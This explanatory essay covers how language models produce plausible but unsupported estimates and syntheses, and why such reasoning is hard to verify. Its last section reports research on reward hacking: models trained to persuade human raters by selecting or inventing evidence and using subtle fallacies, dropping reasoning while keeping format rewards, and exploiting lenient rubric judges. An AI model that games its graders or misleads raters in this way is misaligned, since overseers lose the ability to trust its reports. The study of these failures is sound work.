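# Plausible but Unsupported Reasoning in Language Model Estimates, Projections and Evidence Syntheses

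## What counts as support, and how plausible reasoning can lack it

People often ask large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for facts that someone has already written down. They also ask for answers that nobody has recorded. When a model has to work out an answer, it usually gives reasons too, and those reasons can read well but fail to justify the conclusion.

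Suppose a health official asks how many people in a city need treatment for some condition. The model replies that the city has 1.2 million residents, that a published study found a 3% rate, and that about 36,000 people therefore need treatment. The population figure, the reported rate and the multiplication are all correct. But the study examined people who had come to a clinic, who are more likely than other residents to be ill, and the reply gives no reason to apply their rate to the whole city.

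Connecting them requires the further premise that residents at large need treatment at the same rate as clinic visitors. This premise is missing from the reply and is probably false. If a tenth of the city visits the clinic and only 0.5% of everyone else needs treatment, the total is 3,600 plus 5,400, or 9,000 people, a quarter of the model's figure. But if the sickest residents can't get to a clinic, 36,000 may be too low.

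Public health officials have made the same inference without a language model. India used to estimate its HIV infections by applying the infection rate among pregnant women at public antenatal clinics more or less directly to the whole adult population, then adding cases for patients at clinics for sexually transmitted infections and for other high-risk groups. Dandona, Lakshmi and colleagues (2006), in *A population-based study of human immunodeficiency virus in south India*, checked the method in one district, Guntur, by testing blood from 12,617 people aged 15 to 49 in a stratified random sample. The antenatal rate there was 3%. For the district's roughly 2.57 million people of that age, that rate alone gives about 77,000 infections. The full official method gave 112,635, while the survey gave 45,942. Private doctors had been referring women with known or suspected infections to the public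 hospitals, and poorer people, who had higher infection rates, used those hospitals more.

The national figure had the same weakness. In 2007 the UN's AIDS programme and the World Health Organization cut their estimate for India from 5.7 million people with HIV to 2.5 million, largely because a household survey had for the first time tested a nationally representative sample (Perkins, Khan and Subramanian, 2009, *Patterns and Distribution of HIV among Adult Men and Women in India*). The clinic rates were still good measurements of the people who attend clinics. *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys*, which covers 26 countries, found clinic-based estimates almost always higher than survey-based ones, but in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda the two sources gave similar rates once analysts matched the survey population to the clinic population.

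### The parts of an argument

A conclusion is supported when evidence and valid steps justify it. The figure of 36,000 lacks support, and would still lack it if a full count of the city later produced the same number. Reasoning is plausible when it convinces a reader who does not redo the work. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausible" similarly, for how convincing an explanation is to humans, and contrasts this with faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer.

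A reasoning chain is the series of written steps between a question and an answer. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) splits a chain into base claims, which the checker takes as given, and derived claims, which the model adds. The clinic reply has two base claims (the population, and the rate among clinic visitors in the study) and two derived claims (the product, and the number of residents who need treatment). The paper defines a function E(P, H) that returns the probability that a set of premises P entails a claim H. A chain is "hard-sound" if every derived claim scores exactly 1 given the claims before it. The clinic reply is not hard-sound because, although the multiplication scores 1, the step from the product to the number of residents who need treatment does not.

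Hard soundness is too strict a standard for most estimates, though. Even a perfect random sample of residents would not entail a figure for the whole city. The method of You and colleagues allows scores in between. Given the premises that Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting, a checker might give 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run. Support for an estimate also comes in degrees, and a random sample gives much more of it than a sample from a clinic does. A low score does not mean that a claim is false. The premises do not entail that Sarah lives in Philadelphia, but she may well live there.

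An atomic claim is a statement containing a single piece of information, split from a longer text so that someone can check it. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring machine-written biographies claim by claim, counting a claim as supported when a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, backs it up. This is a narrower sense of support, since it concerns one statement and one source. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adds that an atomic claim should make sense without the sentences around it. That makes facts convenient to check, but it is awkward for checking arguments, which depend on how claims are connected. When the clinic reply is split into a population, a study result, a product and a number of patients, none of these claims contains the inference marked by "therefore".

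A reference answer, such as a measured value or the conclusion of an expert review, is the answer someone uses to score an output. For the clinic question, it could come from a full count of the city. Usually, an official asks such a question because nobody has done that count.

### Right answers and supported answers

A conclusion can be right or wrong whether or not it has support, so there are four combinations. The model's answer is 36,000 throughout the table, and only the evidence behind it and the result of a later full count differ.

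| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Researchers examine 2,000 residents picked at random and find a 3% rate. The full count finds 35,500. | The evidence is the same random sample. The full count finds 49,000, because the sample happened to contain too few people who need treatment. |
| **Unsupported** | The evidence is the clinic study. The full count finds 36,000, because residents who stay away from clinics turn out to need treatment just as often. | The evidence is the clinic study. The full count finds 9,000. |

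A supported conclusion can be wrong by bad luck alone. A 3% rate in a random sample of 2,000 gives an estimate of 36,000 for the city, with a 95% range of roughly 27,000 to 45,000. About one such range in twenty misses the true value, so an analyst who reported this estimate and range would have made no mistake in reasoning even if a later count came to 49,000. The share of true values that fall inside a model's stated ranges is called its coverage, and calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

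*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of compressed models, uses the term "hollow convergence" for a correct answer that rests on hollow reasoning, like the lucky answer from the clinic study. Its scheme assigns every wrong answer to one of four kinds of reasoning failure, so it has no category for a wrong answer reached by good reasoning. That is reasonable for the mathematics problems it was built for, where valid steps from true premises guarantee the right result. But a well-reasoned estimate from a sample can still be wrong, and the scheme would misclassify it as a reasoning failure.

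An official who needs one number for one city can fairly judge it by accuracy alone once the true figure is known. When reading the reply, though, the official has no full count and can judge the number only by the quality of its support. Support also matters when a method is used many times. The clinic method may give the true figure in one city, but across a hundred cities its errors will tend to fall in the same direction, whereas the errors of random samples fall on both sides and largely cancel.

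### Invented facts and invalid inferences

Nothing in the clinic reply is made up, unlike in the best-known failure of language models, usually called "hallucination". Researchers have no agreed definition of that term, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Some apply it to text that departs from its source, some to false statements about the world, and some to logical inconsistency as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives non-existent citations, biographies and facts as its examples. The term "reasoning failure" is hardly more precise. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) use it for significant departures from logical coherence, relevance and factual correctness.

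Broad labels like these cover two errors that call for different checks. In a fabrication, the model invents a fact or a source. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a fabricated citation as one that looks plausible in form and content but matches no real scholarly record on essentials such as title, authors, venue and year. A reader who suspects a fabrication can confirm it by looking up the study and finding that it doesn't exist. In an invalid inference, the conclusion does not follow from the facts, and looking them up does not help much because they are real.

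Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, draw a related distinction between groundedness, which concerns the information given to the model, and validity, which concerns the inference. Suppose a model writes that Albert Einstein died in 1965, when he actually died in 1955. If its source gives the correct date, the step is ungrounded. If the source says only that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at the age of 76, the step is invalid. A checker would find the first error by comparing the step with the source, and the second by redoing the sum.

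A model can also cite a real source that does not support its claim, an error that falls between invention and bad inference. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI tools for legal research, labels such an answer "misgrounded" and uses "fabricated" for one that cites a source that does not exist. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI systems, likewise has separate checks for whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim beside it.

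The clinic error can take this form too. If the model writes that 3% of clinic visitors needed treatment, the citation is accurate, and the error comes later, when the model applies the figure to the whole city. If it writes that "3% of people need treatment" and cites the same study, it misreports the study's finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes several such shifts in summaries of research: a result about specific participants becomes a claim about a whole category of people, a past-tense finding moves into the present tense, or a description becomes a recommendation. Science depends on generalising from samples, so Peters and Chin-Yee treat a broad statement as a mistake only when the evidence is too thin to support it, for instance because the sample is unrepresentative.

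### Estimates, projections and syntheses

The clinic question calls for an estimate, which is a value for a quantity that already exists but that nobody has looked up or measured directly. Another example is "How many people in my town cycle to work?"

Projection means giving a value or a probability for something not yet settled, such as a tenant's heating bill next winter. Evidence synthesis means drawing one conclusion from several sources that differ in quality and may conflict, for example using all the trials to judge whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds.

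A single request can involve an evidence synthesis, an estimate and a projection. To say how many people in a city will need treatment in 2035, a model might combine several studies into one rate, apply it to today's population and then extend the result forward. A mistake about who was in the studies would affect every later step, however carefully the model handled the rest. You et al. use the term "propagated error" for a step that follows correctly from an earlier step that was wrong.

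### How a model comes to write out its reasons

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast body of text. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one of them to the text so far and repeats the process. Each pass through the model produces one token and has a fixed depth of computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue from results in complexity theory that a single pass therefore cannot in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing out steps can get around this limit, because the model puts intermediate results into the text, where later passes can use them. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats these tokens as carriers of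 the computation's state from one cycle to the next. Around 2022, researchers began prompting models with worked examples so that they would write out steps of their own (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), and developers have since trained "reasoning systems" to produce such steps as they work on a task.

Steps that help a model reach an answer need not be valid. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats a model as a function κ that maps a context x to probabilities for what comes next. Whenever y follows from x by some rule of logic, a model that kept to the rule would satisfy κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ for a very small δ. Training to match text does not directly optimise for this, and makes δ small only to the extent that the training text follows the rule. *Position* (2025), which is about models that have had only this first stage of training, gives the example "If Ann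 had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". This suggests the continuation "Ann had lunch", which reads naturally but does not follow.

Højer concludes that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what models do, while Nwadike and colleagues use it for a search that written steps can carry out. On either view, the clinic reply is faulty because it lacks a premise about who goes to clinics. Writing "1.2 million × 0.03" before the total makes the model more likely to multiply correctly, but it does not supply that premise.

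## Why estimates, projections and syntheses are harder to verify than facts

If a model writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, a reader can check the year in any encyclopedia in a minute, however the model came up with it. But no reference work answers the clinic question of how many people in that city need treatment, so a checker has to go back over the model's work or redo it. The effort this takes depends on the task.

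| Task | Example | What a checker has to do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | The year the Suez Canal opened | Find a reliable record and compare | The record, within minutes |
| Estimate | How many people in a town cycle to work | Decide who counts as cycling to work, check each input, ask whether it applies to this town, redo the arithmetic | A count or a good survey, after weeks or months |
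| Projection | A tenant's heating bill next winter | Check the figures for past winters, then judge whether prices, weather and habits will change | The bill, once the winter is over |
| Evidence synthesis | Whether vitamin D tablets prevent colds | Search for trials the answer left out, read and grade every trial, check the results the model took from them, choose a way to combine them | Nothing outright, though a second review or a large new trial would help |

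Researchers who test models can pick questions whose reference answers they already hold. An official with one city to plan for can't.

### When every sentence checks out

In the clinic reply, the inputs and the multiplication are correct, and only the last claim, that about 36,000 residents need treatment, has no source. A checker could pass that claim because the arithmetic is right, or fail it because no document contains it.

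Neither rule separates supported estimates from unsupported ones. Suppose another reply used a random sample of residents, in which 3% also needed treatment. As with the clinic reply, a checker would confirm the inputs and the product but find the total in no document. A lenient checker would therefore pass both replies and a strict one would reject both, although only the reply with the random sample has support. The replies differ in an unstated premise. To find it, a checker has to work out what would make the last sentence follow from the earlier ones, and then has to know enough about clinics to doubt that premise.

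*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) describes such gaps as decisions that a model makes without showing them to the user. In the paper's example, someone asks a model whether we should fear death. The model answers that fear of death is natural but not useful, which replaces the question with an easier one about whether the fear is useful. The clinic reply makes a similar swap by treating all residents as clinic visitors.

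Even when a model states every choice it made, other choices may also have been reasonable. Ye and colleagues compare this to what statisticians call the garden of forking paths. Analysts with the same data and question can reach different conclusions depending on which outliers they exclude or which confounding factors they adjust for, and each choice may be defensible. Suppose one vitamin D trial with 200 people finds 30% fewer colds and another with 1,800 people finds 2% fewer. Averaging the two trials equally gives a 16% reduction, while weighting them by size gives 4.8%. Weighting by size makes sense if both trials measured the same effect, but if the true effect differs between the groups they enrolled, standard methods give the trials more similar weights.

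A checker who redoes a synthesis and gets a different number hasn't necessarily found a mistake, whereas two different dates for the same event mean that at least one is wrong. Statisticians handle this problem with "multiverse analysis", in which they run the defensible versions of an analysis and report how the conclusion changes. Ye and colleagues built a system that does something similar for open-ended questions. It shows the decisions behind each answer and lets users change them. The 15 participants in their study said it helped them see those decisions, but they worked on philosophy, poetry and guidelines for AI behaviour, and none of them had to find a bad estimate.

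Omitted evidence is even harder to spot because everything in the text can be accurate. If a model accurately cites six trials but leaves out a seventh that found no effect, checking the six citations will not reveal the omission. The checker has to repeat the search. A reader also cannot identify the omission partway through the text, since the missing trial might appear later.

Checking an estimate, projection or synthesis by redoing the work is often too expensive to be routine. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take skilled people. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists each complete 50 new tasks of 32 hours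 would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Test tasks like these come with instructions and a scoring method, which someone redoing an evidence synthesis would also have to work out.

### Fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the information that would determine the answer is in the prompt, missing but obtainable, or nonexistent.

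The definitions use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The difference between them, I(X;Y), is the information that the prompt carries about the answer. Majumdar defines the "reliability ceiling" of a task as the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

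R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose the share of residents who need treatment is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, which is two bits of uncertainty. If the prompt always narrows the options to two equally likely values, one bit remains and R* is 1/2. A larger model can't get past this limit, because processing the prompt can't add information about the answer.

Majumdar then splits the shortfall into two parts:

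1 − R* = δr + δu

The resolvable gap, δr, comes from missing context that exists and that someone could in principle supply, such as a database entry or a test result. The subjective gap, δu, comes from context with no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or on taste. In the example, a survey could tell the two remaining values apart, so δr is 1/2 and δu is zero. The two gaps define three classes:

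- Fully verifiable tasks have δr = δu = 0, so the input determines the output. Arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification belong here.
- Ideally verifiable tasks have δr > 0 and δu = 0. The answer is fixed once all the relevant context is in, but some of it is missing from the prompt. Majumdar's examples include factual questions and medical diagnosis.
- Unverifiable tasks have δu > 0, and no amount of context closes the gap. The examples include creative writing and open-ended advice.

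An estimate belongs in Majumdar's middle class of tasks, because the number of people who need treatment has a definite value that a full count would supply. But Majumdar also puts factual questions in this class, so the opening date of the Suez Canal and the clinic question count as the same kind of task. Both can be answered in principle once the missing context is added, but for the canal that context is a line in an encyclopedia, while for the clinic question it may be an examination of 1.2 million people. Majumdar leaves to future work the question of how much effort it takes to add context and verify answers, which is most of the problem for anyone deciding whether to trust an estimate.

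The class also fits recalled facts less well than it seems to, because the ceiling is based on the assumption that a model's information about the answer comes from the prompt. A model that learned the canal's date in training can give it without any more context.

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, sort subjects by the kind of check they need, which helps show how much effort verification takes. A checker can verify mathematics by manipulating symbols and code by running it. An engineering design needs a solver, which can be slow and fragile, and a clinical answer needs someone or something to judge its meaning. By this measure, a diagnosis is much harder to verify than a sum, and so is an estimate whose weakest premise is about who visits clinics.

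Projections don't fit Majumdar's taxonomy, which has only two terms, resolvable and subjective. Next winter's heating bill depends partly on weather that hasn't happened. Nobody can supply that information now, even with a better search, so it isn't resolvable context as Majumdar defines it. Counting the missing information as subjective would put the projection with poetry among the tasks with a permanent gap, but the bill will have a single value by spring. The mathematics could accommodate a third term for facts that don't exist yet.

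An evidence synthesis has features of more than one class. Much of the information missing from the prompt is resolvable, such as the full text of a trial or the number of people who dropped out. But two careful reviewers with the same documents may still disagree about whether a trial with many dropouts should count, or about how large a benefit justifies a recommendation. The second disagreement is partly about values. Since any δu above zero makes a task unverifiable, a review that ends in a recommendation falls in the same class as a poem, even if every defensible method gives nearly the same effect size. It makes more sense to divide the synthesis into parts. It is easy to check whether the model copied a trial's result correctly. Reviewers may disagree about how to weight the trials, but they can give reasons beyond personal taste.

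Majumdar also proves that when such a task has several legitimate answers and the benchmark accepts only one, drawn at random from them, a group of models' scores from two independent runs can't correlate perfectly. The proof doesn't establish how far below one the correlation falls, so the unavoidable noise may be too small to matter. Majumdar recommends several acceptable reference answers for each question. For a synthesis, that could mean comparing a model's conclusion with two or three expert reviews, if they exist.

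The evidence for the ceilings is indirect, because nobody can observe R*. Majumdar looks at benchmarks on which the five best models score nearly the same, which suggests that progress has stopped. In mathematics these scores are close to perfect, while most writing benchmarks level off well below the maximum. The theory predicts this difference, but errors in the answer keys or similar training across models could also make scores cluster below 100%.

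### Cheap checks and what they miss

Some estimates are much easier to test than to produce. A checker may be able to reject a bad number in a few minutes by testing whether the units match, whether the figure exceeds an obvious limit, whether the parts add up to a known total, or whether a different method gives a similar answer.

Suppose automatic counters on a town's roads record 9,000 bicycles each weekday, and a model estimates from this that 9,000 people there cycle to work. The estimate is below the most obvious limit, the town's 28,000 residents with jobs. But the counters record passages, not people, so someone who rides out and back past the same counter is counted twice. If every rider does that, 9,000 passages come from 4,500 people.

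A total gives a stricter test. Suppose a recent census assigned each worker to one main way of getting to work:

| Main way of getting to work | Workers |
|---|---|
| Car | 17,500 |
| Bus or train | 4,000 |
| On foot | 3,000 |
| Works at home | 2,300 |
| Everything else, including cycling | 1,200 |
| Total | 28,000 |

The last category can include at most 1,200 cyclists, so 4,500 is also too high. For 4,500 to be right, the census would have to have overstated the number of drivers by at least 3,300, or nearly a fifth. Most of the other riders who pass the counters must be going to school, to the shops or somewhere outside the town, or passing more than two counters a day.

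The check catches large errors better than small ones. If the true number of drivers is 5% lower than the census figure, 875 more people fall into the last category and the limit rises to 2,075. If it is 5% higher, the limit drops to 325. We can therefore use the census to rule out 4,500 with some confidence, but not to decide between 300 and 1,100. The check also tests only the number, so an estimate of 900 would pass whether the model took it from a good survey or divided the counter total by ten for no reason.

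The clinic estimate would pass too. If a tenth of residents visit the clinic, the 3,600 visitors who need treatment set a lower limit, and the visitors who don't need it set an upper limit of about 1.08 million. The model's figure is well within these limits. The official HIV estimate for Guntur, about 4.4% of the people it covered, would also have passed any check of units or totals. It took the blood survey by Dandona and colleagues to show that the estimate was wrong.

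That survey worked as a second method because it didn't depend on who goes to clinics. Asking the same model again usually doesn't provide that independence. Giannone and colleagues distinguish problems that a model solves on at least some attempts from cases of "systematic failure", in which a faulty early assumption makes nearly every attempt fail, so more attempts don't help. If a model treats clinic visitors as typical residents every time, a hundred replies will all give 36,000 and all will be missing the same premise. A different method can also share the flaw if both rely on records from the same hospitals.

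### How METR grades work without an answer key

METR wants to know whether AI systems could take over AI research. Much of research is judgement, so METR has to score work that no program can grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update of its measurements, included several such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

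Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it. The bar is apparently a little lower than what METR would use. Asking the intended users is a sensible way to grade work that has no reference answer, but it takes their time and depends on what a small group finds useful. Few such tasks exist, so it is also hard to tell how fast models are improving on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

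METR's second approach is to collect judgements beforehand. Its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (summarised in METR, 2026) included a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. A model can rate the same arguments, and the evaluator can compare its scores with the existing ones without convening a new panel each time. In the November update, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The comparison depends on the quality of the original ratings, since a model that agreed perfectly with the raters would share any mistakes they had made.

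METR narrows its claims when it can't measure something well. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks", but wrote only that it was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and thought this unlikely. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress on tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. OpenAI has some evidence that this difference is real. According to Faisal, it reported that its models do less well on the work its own employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

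Even METR's scores on checkable tasks depend on estimates of how long the tasks take people. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. An error in the human times therefore carries over to the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the ranges around the horizons widened by 14%. That figure allows only for random error. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

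The growth rate changed much less, with the doubling time of horizons moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles all of METR's human times also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between any two horizons, and therefore the growth rate, stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong, though, if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

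## How training and persuasive writing let unsound reasoning through

Supported and unsupported estimates are hard to tell apart, and this also affects how models learn. Once a model can predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring system gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes text like the high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring system overlooks a bad step, training can reinforce it.

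*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards by where they fall in the response. An outcome-level reward is zero at every token until the last, when the whole response gets a single score. This score is easy to compute when a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. A step-level reward comes at the end of each reasoning step, so it needs a checker that can judge steps.

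Suppose a developer trains a model on clinic questions from cities that have since completed a full count. In one city, residents who stay away from clinics happen to need treatment as often as visitors do, so the model's answer of 36,000 is right. The outcome reward gives the whole reply full marks, including the unsupported inference from visitors to all residents. In another city, the model chooses its evidence well but makes a mistake in the last multiplication, and the reward penalizes every step, including the sound ones. Over many cities, the clinic method would fail often enough to lose reward overall. Outcome rewards therefore discourage methods that usually give wrong answers, but they don't discourage a bad step that rarely changes the answer on the training questions.

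Correct answers with faulty reasoning are easy to find. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) examined the reasoning behind 100 correct answers from each of six benchmarks, all given by a small model that handles images and text, and found mistakes on every benchmark.

### When only the final answer counts

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how this training affects the written reasoning steps. The researchers trained small models that could already follow instructions, chiefly Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry problems, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. A program scored each final answer between 0 and 1, but nothing scored the reasoning.

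Their measure of "causal importance" tests whether the model uses its reasoning chain. They cut the chain off after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the full chain of T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that is 90% likely to give its answer from the first token onwards scores zero, however long it goes on writing.

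"Sufficiency" tests whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and show the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix puzzle, the model gave more correct answers, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

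Modest changes to the training prevented much of this. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model, with the final answers left out. Causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also tended to raise both, with no loss of accuracy. All these results come from puzzles with exact answers and models of at most 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so we can't infer from them how often the problem occurs when a leading model makes an estimate.

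A similar problem appeared in a task closer to projection. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It gained one more point for using the required format, which included a section for reasoning. Partway through training, one version stopped writing any reasoning but kept collecting the format points. When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before each prediction.

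Two other versions, which had first imitated a small set of worked explanations, both reached 71.35% accuracy. Guessing would give about 25%, because a prediction counted only if it stayed correct when the two ideas swapped places. One version wrote coherent reasoning, while the other wrote less and less and often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date. Their accuracy didn't reveal this difference. Mule and colleagues inspected the reasoning but didn't score its validity, so even the coherent reasoning may not have been valid.

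### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common ways of grading models reward guessing over declining to answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

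If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)c points on average. This is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c), so with a three-point penalty, guessing is worthwhile only when p is above 75%.

This remedy depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in the clinic figure when it shouldn't be, the penalty won't stop it from answering. Yes-or-no grading also works poorly for estimates, because the best reply is often partial. For example, a model could reply that about 3,600 clinic visitors need treatment and that the study gives no rate for anyone else. A test that grades only the citywide total would give this reply no more credit than a wild guess. Even if the test penalized wrong totals, the reply would score no better than "I don't know".

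Some evidence suggests that training has this effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even when a question has no answer. The survey also reports disagreement over whether reasoning models fabricate more than other models do. Some studies find that they do, while others suggest that full training, which combines worked examples with reinforcement learning, reduces the problem.

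*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examined 200 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer and DeepSeek-V3, which lacked reasoning training, gave the right one. Most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. The paper proposes outcome rewards as a possible cause but does not test that explanation. Because the sample includes only R1's failures, it can't show how often reasoning helps.

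### Judges that reward what convinces

When a question has no answer key, a person or another model has to judge the answer. Suppose a model writes two replies to the clinic question. Reply A is the familiar one, with a total of 36,000. Reply B gives the partial answer of 3,600 visitors and explains why the study can't support a citywide figure. A judge scores both against a list of criteria, or rubric, and notices that reply A applies the clinic rate to everyone:

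| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a relevant study | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shows the calculation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a figure for the whole city | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Applies the study only to people it covers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 |

A common training method compares each reply's score with the average for its group. The average here is 7, so training makes replies like B more likely. But if a judge misses the unstated premise and gives reply A the last four points too, A scores 10 against an average of 9, and training makes replies like A more likely instead.

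If the judge notices the problem with probability q, reply A scores 10 − 4q on average, which is more than reply B's 8 when q is below one half. A judge who misses the flaw more than half the time will therefore, on average, teach the model to repeat it. If the rubric lacks the last criterion, even a better judge won't help, because reply A wins 6 points to 4 on the remaining criteria.

In an early experiment with human raters, a model seemed to learn to exploit such misses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to imitate people's judgements and supplies the reward. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

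Training raised the raters' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The raters also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was built for the task. The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write arguments with subtle causal fallacies. In a programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness.

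A later re-examination casts doubt on whether this training was typical. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training process cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. Neither model could therefore learn to favour correct answers, though the one writing the arguments could still learn to make them sound convincing.

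Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings with complete stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model may account for part of the difference. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

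The original raters did accept more wrong answers, and the re-examination does not overturn that result. It gives good reason to doubt that judges who can check the answer would also accept more wrong ones. But judges of estimates usually lack the evidence that would settle whether an estimate is right.

Newer studies use model judges, which can score every answer during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to score answers against a rubric. They compared the judges' scores with those of a panel of three leading models not used in training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the training judge had newly begun to give credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With the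 weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, the judge gave the answer credit for something it didn't state, such as a required reason or qualification. A judge would make this mistake by supplying the premise missing from the clinic reply.

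Using the strong judge did not solve the other problem, that the rubric leaves things out. In the medical run, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. Training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85 and their relevance by 1.10.

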